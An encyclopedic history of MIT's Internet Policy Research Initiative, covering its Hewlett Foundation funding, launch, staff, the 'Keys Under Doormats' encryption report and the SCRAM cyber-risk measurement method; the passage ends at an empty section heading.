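# The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative: founding, Hewlett Foundation funding and institutional history

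## The Hewlett Foundation's 2014 grants to MIT, Stanford and UC Berkeley

The Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) is a technology policy research group in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News reported that faculty and administrators presented the group, then called the Cybersecurity Policy Initiative (CPI), in March 2015 at CSAIL's home, the Stata Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founder, Daniel Weitzner, was a CSAIL researcher who had served as deputy chief technology officer under President Obama. The group began with $15 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private grant-making foundation in Menlo Park, California, which also gave $15 million each to Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley.

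### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett was new to the subject. In *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, a memo to the foundation's board dated 27 March, Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer (2014) asked for $4 million a year for five years to start building a field of cybersecurity policy. Larry Kramer was the foundation's president. The money would come from a nuclear security programme that Hewlett was winding down that year. The board approved the request, and in April the foundation publicly announced the Cyber Initiative as a $20 million commitment.

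Cybersecurity as a whole was well funded. Garcia and colleagues cited a reported $23 billion in Defense Department spending for 2014 to 2019, and $500 million for research and development at the Department of Homeland Security in 2014 alone. They complained that government paid for offensive and defensive systems, companies paid to protect their own data, and the little money that reached think tanks came mainly from companies, which skewed the research towards the effects of government action on industry. Almost nobody funded independent work on questions such as who should govern the Internet, or what information governments and companies should be able to see. One person they interviewed compared the field to nuclear security before Thomas Schelling and others developed a general theory of deterrence.

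They also found that people in the field were cut off from one another. Officials tended to speak of "cybersecurity", engineers of "computer security" and many companies of "information security", and the different terms sometimes hid disagreement about which threats mattered most. Most interviewees could name one or two people they would take a new idea to, usually the same ones. The technical nature of the subject kept the public and most policymakers from fully understanding the possible solutions or supporting them.

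Hewlett's remedy was field building: funding the institutions, training and networks that a new area of study needs, without promoting any particular policy. Garcia and colleagues thought it was too early to back a position, even on the balance between security and privacy. They wanted to connect experts across sectors, pay for broad analyses and fill gaps in research. They also wanted to draw in other funders, because they did not believe that $4 million a year could build a field by itself. The foundation soon adopted the broader name "cyber policy", which covered Internet governance, net neutrality, encryption, surveillance and privacy as well as computer security, so that specialists in each could see themselves as part of the work, according to its *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024).

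The March memo's sample grantees were mostly think tanks, conference organisers and existing research centres. They did not include three large new university programmes, which that budget could hardly have funded.

### The excise tax and the extra $45 million

Kramer explained what changed in a post on the Hewlett Foundation's website that he adapted from a later memo to the board. The April announcement had drawn more interest than he expected, from government, industry and the press as well as would-be grantees. But the field was so undeveloped that neither Hewlett nor any other funder had adequate places to start giving.

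During the summer the foundation found that it would have to pay out more in 2014 than it had budgeted to keep the excise tax on its earnings at 1 percent. In July the board agreed to pay out more and allowed Kramer's staff to ask Berkeley, MIT and Stanford for proposals. In September Kramer told the board that the extra amount could be as much as $50 million, all of which had to be paid out before 31 December. At the same meeting the board put $5 million of this towards humanitarian aid for the Ebola outbreak in Africa. That left up to $45 million, which became three grants of $15 million.

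The tax in question falls on the net investment income of private foundations. Congress introduced it in 1969 so that foundations would bear part of the cost of government and help pay for their own supervision, as the federal tax authority, the IRS, explains in a technical guide. In 2014 the ordinary rate was 2 percent. The IRS's *Tax on net investment income of private foundations* sets out how a foundation could halve it. Write D for the foundation's qualifying distributions in the year (broadly, its charitable spending), A for its assets, p for the average share of assets that it had paid out over the previous five years, and I for its net investment income in the current year. The lower rate applied if

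D ≥ p × A + 0.01 × I.

The last term equals the tax saved by moving from 2 percent to 1 percent. A foundation therefore had to keep up its usual rate of giving and also give the tax saving to charity. The IRS lists a second condition, that the foundation had not been liable for private foundation excise taxes in any of those five years. This presumably refers to penalty taxes, since most foundations owed the investment tax every year.

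Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a foundation has assets of $1 billion, an average payout of 5 percent and investment income of $100 million. Its threshold is $50 million plus $1 million, or $51 million. If it has budgeted only $46 million in grants, it will owe $2 million in tax. If it gives away another $5 million before the year ends, it will owe $1 million. Saving $1 million this way can be worthwhile because a foundation exists to give money away, so the extra grants mostly mean giving sooner and finding someone who can take the money in time.

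The formula included assets, so a good year on the markets raised the threshold. Several years of generous giving also raised it. Kramer's post did not say which of these applied to Hewlett, or how much tax was at stake. Foundations no longer face this deadline because, according to the IRS, a single rate of 1.39 percent replaced the two-rate system for tax years beginning after 20 December 2019.

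The tax rule explains the size and speed of the grants but not their subject, since Hewlett could have met the test with grants for almost any charitable purpose, as the Ebola money shows. The board chose cyber policy because it already had a programme in that field whose plans exceeded its budget.

### Why universities, and why these three

Kramer said he started with universities partly because he expected them to remain the main source of long-term policy analysis, especially by people independent of both government and industry, and the main place where new people would train. He also thought new centres would give other funders somewhere to begin, and that rival universities and think tanks would then start their own programmes. Finally, he considered major research universities among the few institutions that could absorb $15 million at short notice and use it well. He accepted that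 Hewlett would eventually have to support think tanks too, along with places that suited "quirky and unorthodox technology types".

Kramer wrote that each of the three universities he chose already had first-rate faculty and graduate students working on relevant problems, in programmes scattered across its campus. In his view, they lacked the money and impetus to work together, which the grants would supply. This is plausible, though it would have been true of many large universities. Kramer mentioned that there were others to consider, but did not name them or say how they fell short. There was no open competition, and the board settled on the three in July, before it had seen a proposal from any of them.

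The proposals came back to the board for its November meeting with a memo from Kramer. According to the Hewlett Foundation's published summary, the memo covered the basis for the grants and their benefits and risks. The tests Hewlett had set for the whole programme in March give a fair idea of what it hoped for. Garcia and colleagues proposed to ask whether experts from different sectors had begun to work together, whether new frameworks for thinking about cybersecurity had appeared, whether more funders had entered the field, and whether policymakers and companies were using the research. An outside evaluator would look at the results after two years and again after five. Among the risks they named were that government and industry might not want independent research, that the organisations Hewlett funded might fail to bring the two together, and that other funders might stay away. They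 had meant to manage these risks by trying different kinds of grant and adjusting as they learned, but committing $45 million at once to three institutions of the same type left much less room for that.

The Hewlett Foundation's public grant record, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, lists the founding award as $15 million over 60 months, dated 20 November 2014. The records for *Stanford University* and *UC Berkeley* show the same amount and date, but Stanford's term was 36 months. Spread evenly, the grants came to $3 million a year each for MIT and Berkeley and $5 million a year for Stanford. Hewlett had planned to spend $4 million a year on the entire field of cybersecurity. In a joint announcement with the universities, the foundation put its new total at $65 million over five years and called it the largest commitment to cybersecurity by a private donor to date. The three university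 grants made up nearly 70 percent of that total.

### The three plans

MIT proposed that CPI would develop quantitative metrics and qualitative models of how large digital systems behave, and turn them into advice. Weitzner, the principal investigator, compared making cybersecurity policy to making environmental policy without being able to measure carbon in the atmosphere and with no science on what it costs to reduce it. He saw "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science", as Schaffhauser reported in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014). The point of the comparison is that a legislator cannot tell whether a security rule is worth its cost without some idea of how often these systems fail, and why.

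The MIT initiative would draw on three disciplines. Engineers would study the systems in which risks arise, social scientists would explain how institutions behave and frame possible policies, and management scholars would work out how organisations could make good practice routine. Weitzner also listed the first topics: the security of personal health information, the sharing of threat intelligence among banks, policy for drones and self-driving cars, and regional and global agreement on norms for online privacy and security. In its description of the grant, the Hewlett Foundation added the aim of bringing cybersecurity into MIT's curriculum and interesting more of its faculty and students in the subject.

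Stanford's plan was broader and looser. Hewlett's record of the grant lists two themes. Trustworthiness covered the technical and social weaknesses that expose people to risk, and governance included the ethical questions that arise when users of one network hold different values. By the launch, the university had added a third theme, the unexpected effects of technological change. Stanford University's *Cyber Initiative tackles Internet technology concerns* describes an organisation that would start at once and work largely through what the campus already had, with seminars, working groups of faculty and students, internal research awards and help with new courses. George Triantis, a law professor, chaired its steering committee, whose members came from fields including computer science, communication and classics. The Stanford Cyber Initiative could draw on established groups such as the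 Center for International Security and Cooperation and the law school's Center for Internet and Society. This may partly explain why Stanford could plan to spend its money in three years, although neither Stanford nor Hewlett gave a reason for the shorter term.

Berkeley expected the problem of cybersecurity itself to change. Its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, first based in the School of Information, would draw up scenarios of what "cybersecurity" might come to mean and study the technical, political and economic aspects of each. These scenarios would then guide its research on present problems. Steven Weber, a professor at the school, put the horizon at "a few years hence", much nearer than the "decades from now" in The Hill's *MIT wants to set drone cybersecurity policy*. The article was still right about the order of the three universities, with Berkeley looking furthest ahead and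 MIT choosing the questions most immediate to legislators and regulators.

### Was academic work too slow?

Inside Philanthropy, a trade publication on foundations, raised the sharpest doubts at the time in *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2 December 2014). Its writer thought it sensible to build up an academic field but questioned the timetable, arguing that scholars move slowly, that university overheads eat into grants, and that an attacker can create and release a new virus in the time a journal takes to review an article. Hewlett had also given about $2 million to think tanks that year, and the writer was inclined to give the large sums to think tanks and the small ones to universities instead. The article also noted that Kramer was a former academic, most recently dean of Stanford Law School.

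Inside Philanthropy linked Hewlett's larger commitment to the year's news, including a cyberattack on the retailer Home Depot and the US indictment of five Chinese military hackers. It did not mention the tax deadline. The news may well have made the board more willing, but according to Kramer, who was in a position to know, the deadline prompted the grants.

He answered the charge of slowness, in effect, by saying that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the grants. Government and industry were already spending vast sums on present attacks, but hardly anyone was thinking about the lasting consequences of the solutions they adopted. Hewlett wanted to fund work on those consequences, so the speed at which a virus spreads was not relevant to its aim.

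This answers the part of the objection about the virus, but policy has deadlines too. Garcia and colleagues had themselves complained in March that the field lacked thinkers who could keep pace with fast-changing policy decisions. When the grants were announced, regulators were already issuing the first rules for drones and self-driving cars, two of the subjects on Weitzner's list. Even a good framework is less useful if it arrives after the rules are set. This concern applied most to MIT and least to Berkeley, whose subject was less urgent.

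Kramer's case against favouring policy shops was strong on training, since think tanks do not produce graduates, but weaker on independence. Company money did influence much think-tank work on cybersecurity, but foundation money was an obvious remedy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), written by consultants, called the results of the three big grants "less clear" than those of some smaller ones, partly because it was too early to judge them. Inside Philanthropy returned to the subject in 2018 with *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*, which now said that Hewlett's premise had made sense from the start. But that premise was that civil society needs a voice in cybersecurity debates, and a think tank can provide one as well as a university can.

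## How the initiative was set up within MIT

Daniel Weitzner is a lawyer by training who has spent most of his career among engineers. He started at two civil-liberties groups in Washington. According to *Testimony of Daniel J. Weitzner* (2016), his statement to a House subcommittee, he was deputy policy director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a founder and deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology before he joined MIT in 1998.

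At MIT, Daniel Weitzner directed policy work at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, founded there in 1994 to develop the Web's technical standards. He also founded CSAIL's Decentralized Information Group to study the social and technical sides of the Web together, according to the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Daniel J. Weitzner*. His research dealt with what he calls accountable systems, in which software applies legal rules to records of how people have used data and reports any breaches. A hospital might let staff read a patient's file for treatment but not for marketing, and the system would check each recorded use against that rule. Such work needs people who understand the law and people who can write the software, and IPRI later tried to bring them together on a larger scale.

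Weitzner then served on President Obama's transition team and became head of policy at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. From 2011 to 2012, on leave from MIT, he was deputy chief technology officer for Internet policy in the White House, where he worked on privacy, cybersecurity, copyright and the flow of information across borders. He was responsible for the administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, according to MIT CSAIL's *Daniel Weitzner*.

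### The launch of 12 March 2015

MIT launched the policy initiative together with two other cybersecurity programmes, one on technology and one on management. More than 200 students, academics and industry representatives came to the launch event. MIT News reported that L. Rafael Reif, MIT's president, told them that new technologies would require new policies and incentives, and that policies would have to adapt to later technologies.

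Howard Shrobe, a principal research scientist at CSAIL, led the technical programme, Cybersecurity@CSAIL. He wanted systems to be secure by design, so that their owners would not have to patch them after every attack. He said MIT researchers had written an operating system of this kind for one of the first multi-user computers, but the machines of the time were too slow to run its security checks efficiently. Computers had since become about 50,000 times more powerful. His programme would work on systems that are harder to break into, systems that can still carry out secure transactions after a break-in, and systems that repair themselves.

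Stuart Madnick, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, led the Interdisciplinary Consortium for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity, or (IC)3. He cited studies in which authorised users contributed, intentionally or not, to up to 80 percent of security incidents. Better software does little to stop an employee from giving away a password, so (IC)3 would study how organisations manage their people and where they should spend their security budgets.

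Weitzner's policy initiative studied what governments should do. It had a founding grant from Hewlett and was the only one of the three initiatives without company members. BAE Systems, BBVA, Boeing, BP and Raytheon were founding members of Cybersecurity@CSAIL, and members could suggest new lines of research, according to MIT's *About the Initiatives*. (IC)3's members included ExxonMobil and Schneider Electric. Three global corporations joined (IC)3 on condition of anonymity, according to MarineLink's *MIT Launches Consortium to Improve Infrastructure Cybersecurity*.

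This difference mattered because Garcia and colleagues had complained that company money skewed policy research. A group that advises regulators on banks or aircraft makers is easier to believe if those firms do not fund it. But companies can renew their memberships for as long as they find them useful, whereas the founding grant would run out in late 2019.

### The Stop Online Piracy Act

At the launch, Weitzner argued that neither researchers nor policymakers understood the dynamics of cybersecurity very well, but that policymakers were trying to control those dynamics anyway. He said the federal government was spending over $13 billion a year on cybersecurity, about 1 percent of its discretionary budget.

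His example came from his time in the White House, when Congress was debating the Stop Online Piracy Act. The bill would have required Internet service providers to use the domain name system to block websites that distributed pirated material. When someone enters a website's name, their computer gets the matching numerical address from a name server and then connects to it. A provider can therefore block a site by refusing to give its customers the right address.

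Weitzner called this a "seemingly simple proposal". But 83 prominent Internet engineers warned in a letter that tampering with the domain name system could have disastrous consequences. One of them was MIT's David Clark, who had been the Internet's chief architect for most of the 1980s and later became one of IPRI's principal investigators.

Weitzner thought the engineers' intuition was good, but complained that they had relied on it without a formal model of how the domain name system interacts with the rest of the Internet, or an account of how people would behave at large scale. Suppose, for example, that an Internet provider blocks a site and some of its customers switch to a foreign name server that does not. The block mostly works if very few switch, but if millions do, it fails and leaves them dependent on servers that may be unreliable or dishonest. An engineer can say what happens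 to each request, but the number of people who switch depends on how much they want the blocked material and how easy it is to change a setting. Weitzner wanted the initiative to model both the technology and people's behaviour, so he needed social scientists as well as engineers.

The example supports his case less than it first appears to, because Congress shelved the bill in January 2012, after large online protests, without a model. When nearly all experts agree and the public supports them, intuition may be enough. A model would be more useful where experts disagree, or where a legislator accepts that a measure will do some harm and needs to know whether the benefit is greater. Such a model is also much harder to build than Weitzner's comparison with measuring atmospheric carbon implies, because people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

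### From CPI to IPRI

The initiative went through several names in its first year. The Hewlett Foundation made its grant in November 2014 "for the establishment of the Cybersecurity Policy Initiative", and MIT News still used that name on 13 March 2015, the day after the launch. But CRN's *MIT Leaders Tackle Cybersecurity Threats With Hewlett Grant* (2015) had used "MIT Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Research Initiative" on launch day. A week later, *New cybersecurity initiatives launched* (Srivastava, 2015), in MIT's student newspaper, used the same name and shortened it to CIPI. MIT's page about the three programmes used the long name in one paragraph and left out "Research" in another.

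The other two universities had not settled on names either. *Hewlett Foundation funds new MIT initiative on cybersecurity policy* (2016), a repost of an MIT News article about the grants, calls Stanford's programme the "Cyber-X Initiative" and Berkeley's the "Center for Internet Security and Policy", names that neither university kept.

The lasting name appeared by the autumn of 2015, when a group of European and American experts published a report on data privacy that the MIT initiative had helped to organise. The Hunton Privacy Blog's *EU and U.S. Privacy Expert Group Releases Privacy Bridges Report* (21 October 2015) still used the long name, but MIT CSAIL's *US & Europe need “privacy bridges” for personal data*, about the same report, called Weitzner director of the "MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative". He introduced himself to Congress the same way in April 2016. MIT CSAIL's undated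 profile *djweitzner* has "Internet Policy Engineering Initiative", which is probably a mistake. The profile also dates the start of his White House post to 2010, a year earlier than his testimony does.

MIT does not seem to have announced or explained the name change. The new name left out "cybersecurity", but MIT's *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* (2017), the laboratory's annual report for 2016–17, listed the subject first among IPRI's six research areas.

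Sources date the founding to 2014 or 2015, depending on whether they count from the grant or the public launch. Hewlett and the universities announced the "establishment" of the new programmes in November 2014, when Hewlett awarded the money. Both dates are defensible, although in November 2014 the initiative was little more than a plan, a budget and a director. It was not yet called IPRI at either date.

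### A centre in CSAIL with a wider remit

IPRI is a centre within CSAIL, and the 2016–17 annual report listed it alongside Cybersecurity@CSAIL and the W3C. MIT nevertheless meant it to serve the whole university. The reposted MIT News article compared it to the MIT Energy Initiative, which had drawn on faculty from across the campus, including social scientists, for policy studies of nuclear power, coal, natural gas and the electric grid.

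The initiative's research areas were cybersecurity, privacy, communication networks, critical infrastructure, "machine understanding" and "Internet experience". Machine understanding meant getting autonomous machines to explain their decisions, so that people could challenge those decisions and settle who was liable for them. Internet experience covered Internet governance and how society uses the technology.

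In slides about the initiative's work in 2017, Weitzner (2020) named 18 leaders and principal investigators, including himself. Nine came from CSAIL or the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, including Clark, Berners-Lee, Hal Abelson and Gerald Sussman. Five came from Sloan, and one each came from political science, anthropology, urban planning and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre. The initiative also had 25 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and 13 postdocs, research scientists and affiliates.

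The senior group brought together engineering, social science and management, as planned, but not in equal numbers. Half of its members were computer scientists. Only Ken Oye, a political scientist, and Michael Fischer, an anthropologist, came from social science departments, although the five members from Sloan included economists such as Andrew Lo and Simon Johnson.

Several of the research groups were also older than the initiative, including Clark's Advanced Network Architecture group and App Inventor, a tool that lets beginners build phone apps. Kramer had expected this, since he saw the grants as a way to connect work already going on across each campus. Because these groups already existed, it is hard to say how much of what IPRI's researchers published would have existed without Hewlett's money.

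IPRI reached the rest of MIT partly by handing out grants of its own. In May 2017 it awarded $1.5 million to five early-stage projects, according to MIT News' *New funding enables work on Internet policy and cybersecurity for key infrastructure*. The sum equals a tenth of the founding grant, which is probably where it came from. The projects were:

- a way for companies to pool encrypted data so that researchers could measure the risk of cyberattacks across the economy (Lo and the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan);
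- software that finds weaknesses in city infrastructure such as water networks and suggests countermeasures (Shrobe);
- the effects on international trade of governments hiding spyware in Internet-connected products (Johnson and Madnick);
- digital services, privacy and open data in Indian cities (Chintan Vaishnav of Sloan and Karen Sollins of CSAIL);
- a guide to negotiating with people who attack urban infrastructure (Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning).

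The list covers a good range of subjects, but only two teams (Lo and Vaikuntanathan, and Vaishnav and Sollins) brought together people from different parts of MIT. The other recipients worked alone or with a colleague from the same school. Shrobe and Madnick, who ran the two programmes with company members, were both among the recipients, so the separation between foundation money and company money did not extend to the researchers. This overlap is hard to avoid when a university has only a few experts on a subject. It also meant that the three programmes were connected, as Reif had said they should be.

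### Who ran it

Weitzner set the direction as founding director, and Taylor Reynolds ran the initiative day to day as technology policy director. Reynolds was responsible for carrying out its strategic plan and building a community of researchers and students across MIT's departments, according to MIT's page *Taylor Reynolds*.

Reynolds is an economist with a doctorate from American University and an MBA from MIT. He worked at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the World Bank and the UN's International Telecommunication Union before becoming a senior economist at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where he led the unit on the information economy. Much of his work there dealt with how to compare broadband prices between countries and how to measure the size of the Internet economy and the monetary value of personal data. This experience suited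 an initiative that had promised policymakers metrics. His MIT page does not give his arrival date, but the last OECD paper it lists is from 2014, so he probably joined when the initiative began or soon after. He has since returned to the World Bank.

R. David Edelman joined in March 2017 after six years in the Obama White House, where he had worked on international cyber policy for the National Security Council and then as special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy. MIT hired him to direct a new Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security (TENS) within IPRI. The project was to hold regular seminars, publish research and build a group of experts in Cambridge, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former White House adviser to lead new cybersecurity project at MIT*. Weitzner said that Edelman's government experience would help the initiative choose research questions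 that policymakers cared about.

Edelman divided his time between CSAIL and MIT's Center for International Studies, which works mainly in the social sciences. The center's director, Richard Samuels, hoped Edelman would help build a "critical bridge" between the two, according to the center's *Technology and national security expert, David Edelman, joins MIT* (2017). This partly strengthened IPRI's link to the social sciences, the weakest part of its structure. Edelman later became IPRI's director of public policy.

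Weitzner, Reynolds and Edelman had all worked in government, which gave IPRI an advantage over a purely academic centre, particularly on the timing of policy decisions. It also brought IPRI close to some of the officials it hoped to advise, and Weitzner and Edelman had served the same president. None of the three was a professor while running IPRI. Research and administrative posts at MIT usually depend on outside money, so the people who kept the initiative running had more to lose when a grant ended than the professors who led much of its research.

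## What the initiative produced: encryption, cyber risk, teaching and AI policy

MIT had promised policymakers metrics, models, and students trained in both technology and policy, but the initiative's first well-known product was a report on encryption with hardly any numbers.

### "Keys Under Doormats"

In July 2015, less than four months after the launch, 15 computer scientists and security experts published *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which argued against laws that would guarantee governments access to encrypted data. The paper was a response to James Comey, the director of the FBI, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, who worried that encryption was putting evidence beyond the reach of the police. Both wanted companies to be able to produce readable data whenever the authorities had a warrant, an arrangement the group called "exceptional access".

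They included Whitfield Diffie, who discovered the concept of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA, one of its best-known systems. Five of the 15 were at MIT: Rivest, Hal Abelson, Jeffrey Schiller, Michael Specter and Weitzner. Most of the group had written a report together in 1997, when the US government wanted companies to store copies of encryption keys with trusted third parties. The government dropped the idea in 2000.

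When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, her phone typically makes a temporary key, encrypts the message with it, and then encrypts the temporary key with Bob's public key. Only Bob's private key can decrypt the temporary key. MIT's *Recitation 25*, a set of notes for a class on the report, explains that the simplest way to let the police read the message is to encrypt a second copy of the temporary key with a key that the government or a third party holds. If Alice and Bob live in different countries, the police in both may want a copy of the temporary key.

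Abelson and colleagues saw three general problems with this. The first concerns forward secrecy, the practice of deleting temporary keys right after use so that someone who steals a server's key today cannot read yesterday's messages. A police key has to keep working, so anyone who steals it can also unlock old messages they have recorded. Weitzner, speaking to MIT News, compared this to keeping sensitive letters in an unlocked office after reading them instead of shredding them.

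The second problem is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test the new features. The police would mostly use them in secret, which would make flaws harder to find. Even short, public designs can contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. Researchers published the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity, in 1978, and nobody found the flaw in its public-key version until 1995.

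The third is that the keys would be an extremely attractive target. Engineers normally keep valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for that to be practical. The authors' best example came from Greece, where a software upgrade in 2003 added wiretapping features to a Vodafone telephone switch. The company had not bought these features and could not audit their use. Someone switched them on and tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months. This is good evidence because the intruder used the kind of feature that governments wanted to require.

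Jurisdiction might be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Abelson and colleagues asked whether a British developer whose app had users in China would have to give the Chinese police access. Criminals could also get their software from a country that did not cooperate.

The authors did not object to surveillance under a lawful warrant. They wanted governments to publish a concrete technical proposal that others could check for weaknesses, and they listed about 25 questions it should cover, such as which systems would be included and who would be liable if the access mechanism failed. They argued that legislators should reject the idea until governments published such a proposal.

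MIT News reported that Weitzner, the initiative's director, "spearheaded" the work. In the acknowledgments, the authors credit the initiative with helping to convene them and produce the final version, and thank Alan Davidson, then at the New America Foundation, a think tank, for his part in the early discussions. The group had already applied much of its expertise to the same question in 1997, so Hewlett's money did not create it. But field-building money was meant to pay for work like getting 15 people at many institutions to agree on a detailed text, and the initiative did this quickly.

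### The FBI's reply and the White House decision

Comey testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 8 July 2015, the day after the report came out. The committee's chairman entered the report into the record at the start of the hearing, according to the published transcript, *Counterterrorism, Counterintelligence, and the Challenges of "Going Dark"* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2018). But the committee had not invited any technical experts to testify, as The Intercept (2015) pointed out.

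Comey told the senators that he had read the executive summary and gone through the rest "pretty quickly". He had never heard the term "exceptional access", and said he wanted "ordinary access", in which a judge issues an order and the company can comply. His best argument was that some very large providers already worked this way. They encrypted messages in transit but could read them on their own servers, because they needed to see the content to sell advertising. He did not think these providers considered their systems materially vulnerable.

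Abelson and colleagues had partly answered this already by pointing out that Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, so even a company with excellent engineers could lose control of such a system. The breach shows that the risk is real. But many people knowingly accept some risk in exchange for other benefits, such as a free email account, so the breach does not show that the risk outweighs the benefit to the police.

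Neither side could quantify the trade-off. Comey did not know how many investigations encryption had stopped, and he doubted that the FBI could collect reliable figures, because agents often did not seek a wiretap once they saw that a suspect used an encrypted app. A senator cited the Manhattan district attorney's count of 74 cases in six months in which investigators could not get information from seized phones. Comey knew of no government analysis of how weaker encryption would affect American cybersecurity. He also conceded that nobody could guarantee the safety of a stockpile of keys. "Maybe the scientists are right," he said, but he was not ready to give up.

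*Keys Under Doormats* did not estimate how often thieves would steal the keys, how much damage this would do, or how many crimes would go unsolved without access. In March Weitzner had complained that the engineers who opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act relied on intuition and had no formal model. The paper described specific mechanisms and real failures in much more detail than their letter, but it also relied mainly on expert judgement. It was closer to the "qualitative models" in MIT's 2014 plan than to the metrics. I think this was reasonable, because a precise estimate of the risk of key theft would not have been very useful when nobody had designed the system.

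In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek legislation. Perlroth and Sanger (2015) wrote in *Obama won't seek access to encrypted user data* that it had "essentially agreed" with Apple, Google, Microsoft and the group of cryptographers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had largely reached the same conclusion as the July report. Officials were also motivated by the fear that China would demand the same access from American companies, and by the recent theft of a huge number of government personnel files by Chinese hackers, which made it hard to argue that the government could keep keys safe. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had also lobbied the White House.

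According to the notes for the MIT class, the report influenced the administration. This is probably right, given the timing and the similar reasoning, but Perlroth and Sanger quoted no official who said so. The companies and the Chinese would also have influenced the decision anyway. The report won a 2016 award from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to MIT CSAIL's *Cybersecurity paper on government backdoors earns 2016 EFF award*. The award is weaker evidence of influence, since the foundation campaigns for encryption, one of the report's authors co-founded it and Weitzner used to work there.

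Lin (2015), in *The Administration Decision on Encryption Policy*, noted that without legislation the decision could last only until the next administration, and that a terrible attack planned with encrypted messages might change the politics. The Manhattan district attorney's office soon called for access to encrypted phones, according to the BBC's *US attorney calls for access to Google and Apple phones*. Ten years later the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest protection from British users, according to the EFF (2025). Abelson and colleagues had asked in 2015 how many companies would pull out of countries that required access, but Apple stayed in Britain.

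### SCRAM and the measurement of cyber risk

The initiative's most direct attempt to produce the promised metrics was SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). Companies rarely disclose what attacks cost them because they worry about their reputations and their competitors. They could pool their figures through a trusted third party, but Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* describes the danger that a hacker could then steal everything from one place. Storing encryption keys for police access creates much the same problem.

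*SCRAM* (2020), a paper by Vaikuntanathan, Weitzner, Zhang and other MIT colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes a way for companies to calculate combined figures without showing their own data to one another or to the researchers. The method probably grew out of the project on pooling encrypted data that IPRI funded in 2017.

Cryptographers call this multi-party computation. SCRAM's own cryptography is more elaborate, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation is possible. Suppose that firms A, B and C lost $500,000, $200,000 and $800,000 to malware, and want to know the total. Each firm splits its loss into three random parts that add up to the true figure, keeps one part, and sends one to each of the others. In thousands of dollars:

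| | Part that A holds | Part that B holds | Part that C holds | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's loss | 900 | −600 | 200 | 500 |
| Firm B's loss | −300 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Firm C's loss | 250 | 650 | −100 | 800 |
| Sum | 850 | 150 | 500 | 1,500 |

Each firm then adds up the parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums, 850, 150 and 500, add up to the true total of 1,500. Firm A has seen −300 from B and 250 from C, but it can't tell from either number what B or C lost.

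In general, if firm i has loss xᵢ and gives firm j the part rᵢⱼ, then

Σⱼ rᵢⱼ = xᵢ for each firm i, so Σⱼ (Σᵢ rᵢⱼ) = Σᵢ xᵢ.

The order of addition makes no difference, so the firms can add up the parts without reconstructing any one firm's loss. A real system does the arithmetic modulo a large number, where totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that each part on its own looks completely random.

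Such a method protects the inputs, but the result can still reveal information about them. If only two firms take part, each can subtract its own loss from the total to learn the other's. With seven firms, six would have to collude to learn the seventh's. Encryption also cannot show whether a firm left out an embarrassing incident or guessed at its cost.

The first study included seven firms. They averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, and together supplied data on 50 security incidents, according to Finadium. The researchers examined which defensive steps the firms had failed to take that might have prevented each incident. MIT CSAIL's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that three kinds of failure had the largest total losses, each above $1 million, including failure to prevent malware attacks.

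These losses look small for companies of this size. The seven firms average $24 billion in annual revenue, or $168 billion combined, and $1 million is about 0.0006 percent of that. The wearables company Garmin, CSAIL's example of a malware victim, reportedly paid a $10 million ransom, and one incident like that could have changed the ranking. Unless the totals were far above $1 million, the study mostly captured routine incidents. Much of the danger from cyberattacks comes from rare and very expensive incidents, and a sample of fifty is too small to say much about those.

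Besides a ranking of losses, a company deciding where to spend its money needs to know how much each defence would reduce its expected losses and what it would cost. Fixing a failure that causes large losses may be very expensive, while a smaller one may cost almost nothing to fix.

SCRAM only partly delivered the measurement that Weitzner had promised in 2014. He had compared it to measurements of carbon in the atmosphere, which are useful to governments because scientists repeat them for decades and sample representative air. SCRAM was new, and its first measurement covered seven very large companies. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* presented it mainly as a tool for companies, which need to know their own weaknesses. Legislators would also want to know about hospitals, small businesses and local governments, and whether security was getting better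 or worse.

SCRAM removed one good excuse for keeping losses secret. It is still hard to get enough organisations to take part regularly and count their losses in the same way, but that is a problem for regulators or insurers more than cryptographers. Work on the system continued at MIT, where Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, which had Lo and Reynolds among its advisers, developed its privacy techniques. But in May 2025, more than ten years after the founding grant, the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* found that the gap Weitzner had described remained, with policymakers still struggling with widely varying estimates of what incidents cost and inconsistent ways of collecting data.

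### Teaching engineers and lawyers together

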